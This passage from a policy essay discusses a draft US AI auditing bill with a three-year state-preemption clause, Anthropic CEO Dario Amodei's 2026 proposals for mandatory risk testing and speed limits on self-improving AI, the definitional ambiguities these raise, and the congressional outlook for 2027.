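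The draft requires a developer to hire an auditor and hand over records, but it is unclear whether the developer must do anything if the auditor finds its precautions inadequate. The agency might try to resolve this by regulation, though Bullock warns that courts have become sceptical of agencies that read their powers broadly. The draft would also override, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. No existing federal statute uses that phrase to override state laws, so developers could spend much of the three years litigating which state laws still applied.

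Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed stricter duties. On 10 June 2026, two days before the export-control order, he published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which contrasts AI's rapid progress with slow political institutions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's accompanying proposal would tie penalties to worldwide revenue and raise them for repeated violations. If the law counted each later release as a new violation, rising penalties would make it riskier to continue contested conduct during an appeal.

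In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

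The number of days in that suggestion is a rule, but the other terms would need definitions. A developer could dispute whether its new model is "much stronger" if it scores 20% higher on one test and the same on another. It could also dispute whether "helps to build" covers engineers using the model to fix a small bug in the training software. A hybrid could list the tests and the forbidden uses, and let the regulator add to both lists.

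Anthropic, like OpenAI in California, has a commercial interest in duties that smaller competitors would find harder to afford. This gives legislators a reason to ask people outside these companies to draft the definitions.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and may pass an AI bill. President Trump, who could veto it, has dismissed calls for regulation.
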